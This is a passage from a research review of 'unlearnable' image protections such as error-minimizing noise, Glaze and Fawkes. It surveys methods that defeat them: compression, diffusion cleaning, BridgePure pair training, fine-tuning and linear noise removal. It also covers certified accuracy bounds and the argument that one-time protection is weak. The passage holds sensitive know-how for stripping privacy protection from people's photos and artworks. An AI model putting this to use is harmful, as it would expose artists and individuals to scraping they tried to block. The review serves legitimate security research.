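With JPEG compression, accuracy was 81.5% with error-minimizing noise and 85.4% without it, so most of the loss comes from the compression itself. These results don't support Jiang and colleagues' description of compression as ineffective against the noise.

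Compression works less well on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. JPEG reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 74.5% to 57.8%. Grayscale conversion restored accuracy to 67.5% for error-minimizing noise and 57.3% for robust noise, compared with 71.8% on clean grayscale pictures. For synthetic patterns, JPEG gave the best result, 53.5%.

A company doesn't know which noise was added, so it may have to train a model for each kind of compression. If it has a few clean pictures to test on, it could then keep the best model. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also tested noise designed to survive compression and found that it did not reliably protect the data.

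### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. It can also remove protective noise. Jiang and colleagues clean each picture in three steps:

1. Add enough random noise to drown out the protective noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the random noise step by step. At each step, push the result towards the protected picture, both in its pixel values and in the features that another network extracts.
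3. Repeat the first two steps several times.

If $x+\delta$ is the protected picture, $z$ standard random noise and $\bar\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1, the first step produces

$$\tilde x=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z.$$

On a scale where pixels range from −1 to 1, the usual noise limit of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. With $\bar\alpha=0.9$, the protective noise is at most 0.06 and the random noise is typically about 0.32, or five times as large. Adding more random noise would hide the protection better but also erase more of the picture, so several mild rounds work better than one strong round. The push in the second step helps preserve the content. It aims for the protected picture because the company doesn't have the original, and the two look almost the same.

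The table gives accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.3% | 78.8% | 96.2% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 21.2% → 93.1% | 14.8% → 70.9% | 13.9% → 94.7% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 20.5% → 92.2% | 10.9% → 65.3% | 11.6% → 89.9% |
| Synthetic patterns | 15.0% → 92.4% | 4.1% → 68.7% | 7.3% → 93.3% |
| Adversarial | 7.8% → 90.8% | 8.6% → 68.0% | 41.0% → 94.9% |

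The method did well against every kind of noise, whereas compression's success depends on choosing the right change. An earlier diffusion method, AVATAR, scored 85.7% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10, even though its diffusion model had learned from the original training pictures, which a company wouldn't have.

Jiang and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 10,000 unprotected, unlabeled test pictures for each CIFAR dataset. They also measured the final classifier's accuracy on the test set, so the overlap could inflate the results. The effect is probably small, because a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 instead still restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 92.1% for error-minimizing noise and 89.1% for synthetic patterns.

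Even a diffusion model trained only on photographs of house numbers restored accuracy to 89.3% and 85.6% on CIFAR-10, but only to 52.9% and 54.1% on CIFAR-100. A company therefore doesn't need unprotected pictures of the same people or objects, although similar pictures help when there are many classes.

Cleaning also removed nearly all of the protection from Unlearnable Clusters, the method from Ma and Jiang's group that needs no labels. On photographs of pets, with the contrastive method SimCLR, the model wasn't very accurate even without the noise, at 48.3%. The noise reduced accuracy to 17.9%, and cleaning restored it to 46.0%. For the version that uses CLIP, cleaning raised accuracy from 26.1% to 47.5%.

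Cleaning also worked against contrastive poisoning, raising SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.9% to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% on clean pictures. A contrastive form of adversarial training reached 79.3%.

According to Jiang and colleagues, their method takes about 70% less training time than adversarial training, because it cleans each picture once and then trains normally. This comparison doesn't seem to include the time to train the diffusion model. Starting from an existing diffusion model cuts that training from 80,000 steps to 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

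### Learning to undo the noise from examples

The diffusion model above captures what ordinary pictures look like but uses no information about the protection method. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) assume that the company has more information because the protection is available as a public tool, as Glaze is. Artists use Glaze to keep image generators from copying their style.

The company first collects a few unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones. These could be pictures the person posted before using the tool, photographs someone else took at a party, or pictures of an artist's work in a gallery. The tool doesn't check who owns the pictures, so the company can run them through it to get pairs with and without protection.

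The company uses these pairs to train a *diffusion bridge*, a model that starts from a protected picture instead of random noise and gradually changes it into the unprotected version. The bridge could memorize the pairs instead of learning a general rule if there are very few of them, so the researchers add a little random noise to the protected pictures. Once trained, the bridge can clean pictures that the company has only in protected form.

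Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including error-minimizing and robust noise. The CIFAR-10 model was 94.01% accurate on clean pictures and 23.79% accurate with error-minimizing noise. They report that a limited number of pairs brought accuracy almost back to its original level, and that BridgePure consistently did better than earlier cleaning methods. It also worked on paintings protected with Glaze and a similar tool, Mist.

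This result is a problem for anyone who wants to make protection easy to use. Downloadable generators such as UnSeg's have this weakness, and a service like the one proposed for T2UE would too. Keeping a tool private would prevent this, but then most people couldn't use it. The researchers suggest combining several kinds of protection. They also point out that protecting pictures online does little if unprotected copies are available elsewhere.

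### Useful features in a ruined model

A model trained on protected pictures can be surprisingly easy to repair, although Li and colleagues write in their survey that unlearnable data often does permanent damage.

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with error-minimizing noise. They then fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training set, allowing only a small change to its weights, and accuracy rose from around 10% to nearly 80%. This team, led by researchers at Australia's national science agency, is separate from the one behind BridgePure.

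With 20% of the clean training set, accuracy reached 78.55% on CIFAR-10 and 43.01% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't show that the protected pictures were useful, because in the original tests of error-minimizing noise, a model trained on only the clean 20% of CIFAR-10 was 84.30% accurate. A company with that many clean pictures could discard the protected ones. The result with 5% to 10% of the clean set is more suggestive, but a fair test would compare it with a model trained on the same clean pictures alone.

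*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* also finds that a network trained on protected pictures learns some useful features as well as the shortcut, and that giving those features more weight can lead to high accuracy on clean pictures. The ordinary test makes the model look worse than it is, because the final layer relies on the noise.

The same paper describes a way to remove linearly separable noise without a diffusion model. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the protected pictures. Since such a classifier finds the noise much easier to learn than the objects, its weights mostly point in the directions of the noise. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the trainer removes them from each picture,

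$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x,$$

and trains a deep network on what is left. This should work best when all pictures in a class share a pattern, and do little against noise that a linear classifier can't fit.

### A certificate for unlearnable data

All the results so far come from particular training methods, and a company might find a better one. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted an upper bound on the accuracy of models trained on protected data. They also object that low test accuracy is weak evidence of how good the noise is. Ye and colleagues make a related argument. In their tests, models trained on data with targeted adversarial noise had the lowest test accuracy, but that noise scored worst on their own measure of unlearnability.

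The ideal bound would be the highest accuracy that any model trained on the data could achieve, but nobody can check every model. Wang and colleagues instead examine models whose weights are close to those of one surrogate:

1. Train a surrogate on the protected pictures. Call its weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and measure the model's accuracy on clean pictures. Do this 1,000 times.
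3. Sort the 1,000 accuracies and take the one at the quantile
$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$
moving up slightly to allow for sampling error.

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result guarantees that, for any vector of length at most $\eta$, shifting the surrogate's weights by that vector and then adding fresh random noise will, with probability at least $q$, produce a model whose accuracy is no higher than the bound.

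The main tests used $q=0.9$. With $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, the quantile is $\Phi(1.28+1.25)\approx0.994$, so the bound depends on the best few of the 1,000 models.

The researchers also designed noise to lower the bound. They generate it much like error-minimizing noise, but add random changes $\varepsilon$ to the surrogate's weights during the process:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\ell\big(f'_{\theta+\varepsilon}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

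With the same settings, the bound was 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on 100 classes of ImageNet, all close to random guessing. Computing the bound took about one GPU-hour for each CIFAR dataset and 26.4 for ImageNet.

An accuracy bound close to chance doesn't rule out training methods that recover most of the accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to ordinary error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, the bound was 14.33%, compared with 13.43% for their own noise in that test. Yet adversarial training reaches about 85% accuracy on pictures with ordinary error-minimizing noise. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover the adversarially trained model.

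The certificate is about random weights, but a company doesn't choose its weights at random. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so random noise with $\sigma=0.8$ typically moves the model a distance of about $0.8\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx2{,}650$, far more than the extra shift of 1. Random changes this large are very unlikely to produce one of the few weight settings that make a model accurate, whereas training adjusts the weights to reach them.

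In the team's own repair test, a model trained normally on their protected CIFAR-10 pictures was 11.62% accurate, and fine-tuning it on 20% of the clean data raised this to 72.37%. Most of the accuracy returned within a distance of 1. The new noise protected the data better than ordinary error-minimizing noise, with which accuracy recovered to 78.55%, but both results are far from the certified bound.

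Wang and colleagues argue that the certificate can still cover normally trained models. They trained ten on the protected pictures and found that the differences between their weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, well within the range of the random noise. But across 11 million weights, this amounts to a distance of about 33. The bound doesn't apply to a model just because the random noise could in principle produce it. The researchers acknowledge a gap between the certified bound and the true maximum, and leave covering a wider range of models, including adversarially trained ones, to future work.

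### Whether one-time protection is worth having

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022), Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this kind of protection has a basic disadvantage because a person can't change a photo after a company has downloaded it, while the company can keep trying new methods, including ones designed with knowledge of the protection.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs to mislead face recognition. Waiting for better recognition models could be enough for a company to defeat the tools. A company that wanted to act sooner could run its own photographs through a tool and train a model to ignore the changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the comparison with an arms race, in which the protector can respond to a new attack, because an improved tool protects only photographs that aren't online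 yet.

Fawkes and LowKey work differently from error-minimizing noise, but the argument applies to both. Error-minimizing noise appeared at a conference in 2021, and by January 2023 grayscale conversion could defeat it. Robust noise, introduced in 2022, stayed effective for about a year. Anyone who had posted protected pictures in the meantime lost the protection without being told.

The main counter-argument is that protection can be worthwhile without being permanent if it makes scraping more expensive. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, proposes judging unlearnable data partly by the extra data, computing time, further training and queries to the protection tool needed to recover a usable model. By this standard, a method that only forces a company to train adversarially still has some value.

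For most of the noise discussed here, though, the extra work seems small. Converting a picture to grayscale takes almost no computation, while making TUE noise for it takes thousands of gradient calculations. Diffusion cleaning takes more computation than grayscale, but the company only has to acquire the diffusion model once and can use it on any number of pictures. The extra work would matter more if people used many different kinds of noise and a company couldn't tell which kind each picture had.

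The counter-argument is stronger when a company doesn't know that any pictures are protected. If a few people protect their photographs in a dataset of millions, overall accuracy hardly changes, so the company has no obvious reason to look for a countermeasure. But the noise still has to survive the company's routine image processing, such as compression.

How long the protection has to last depends on whether a company keeps the pictures. If it trains one model and deletes them, two years may be enough. If it keeps them, it can train again as soon as a countermeasure appears, and the pictures will still be useful because a face doesn't change much in two years.

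Research on new noise has not yet solved the problem. *DiffUE* (2026), which makes unlearnable examples with a diffusion model, still describes strong robustness to adaptive retraining as a challenge, particularly when the images must also look good.
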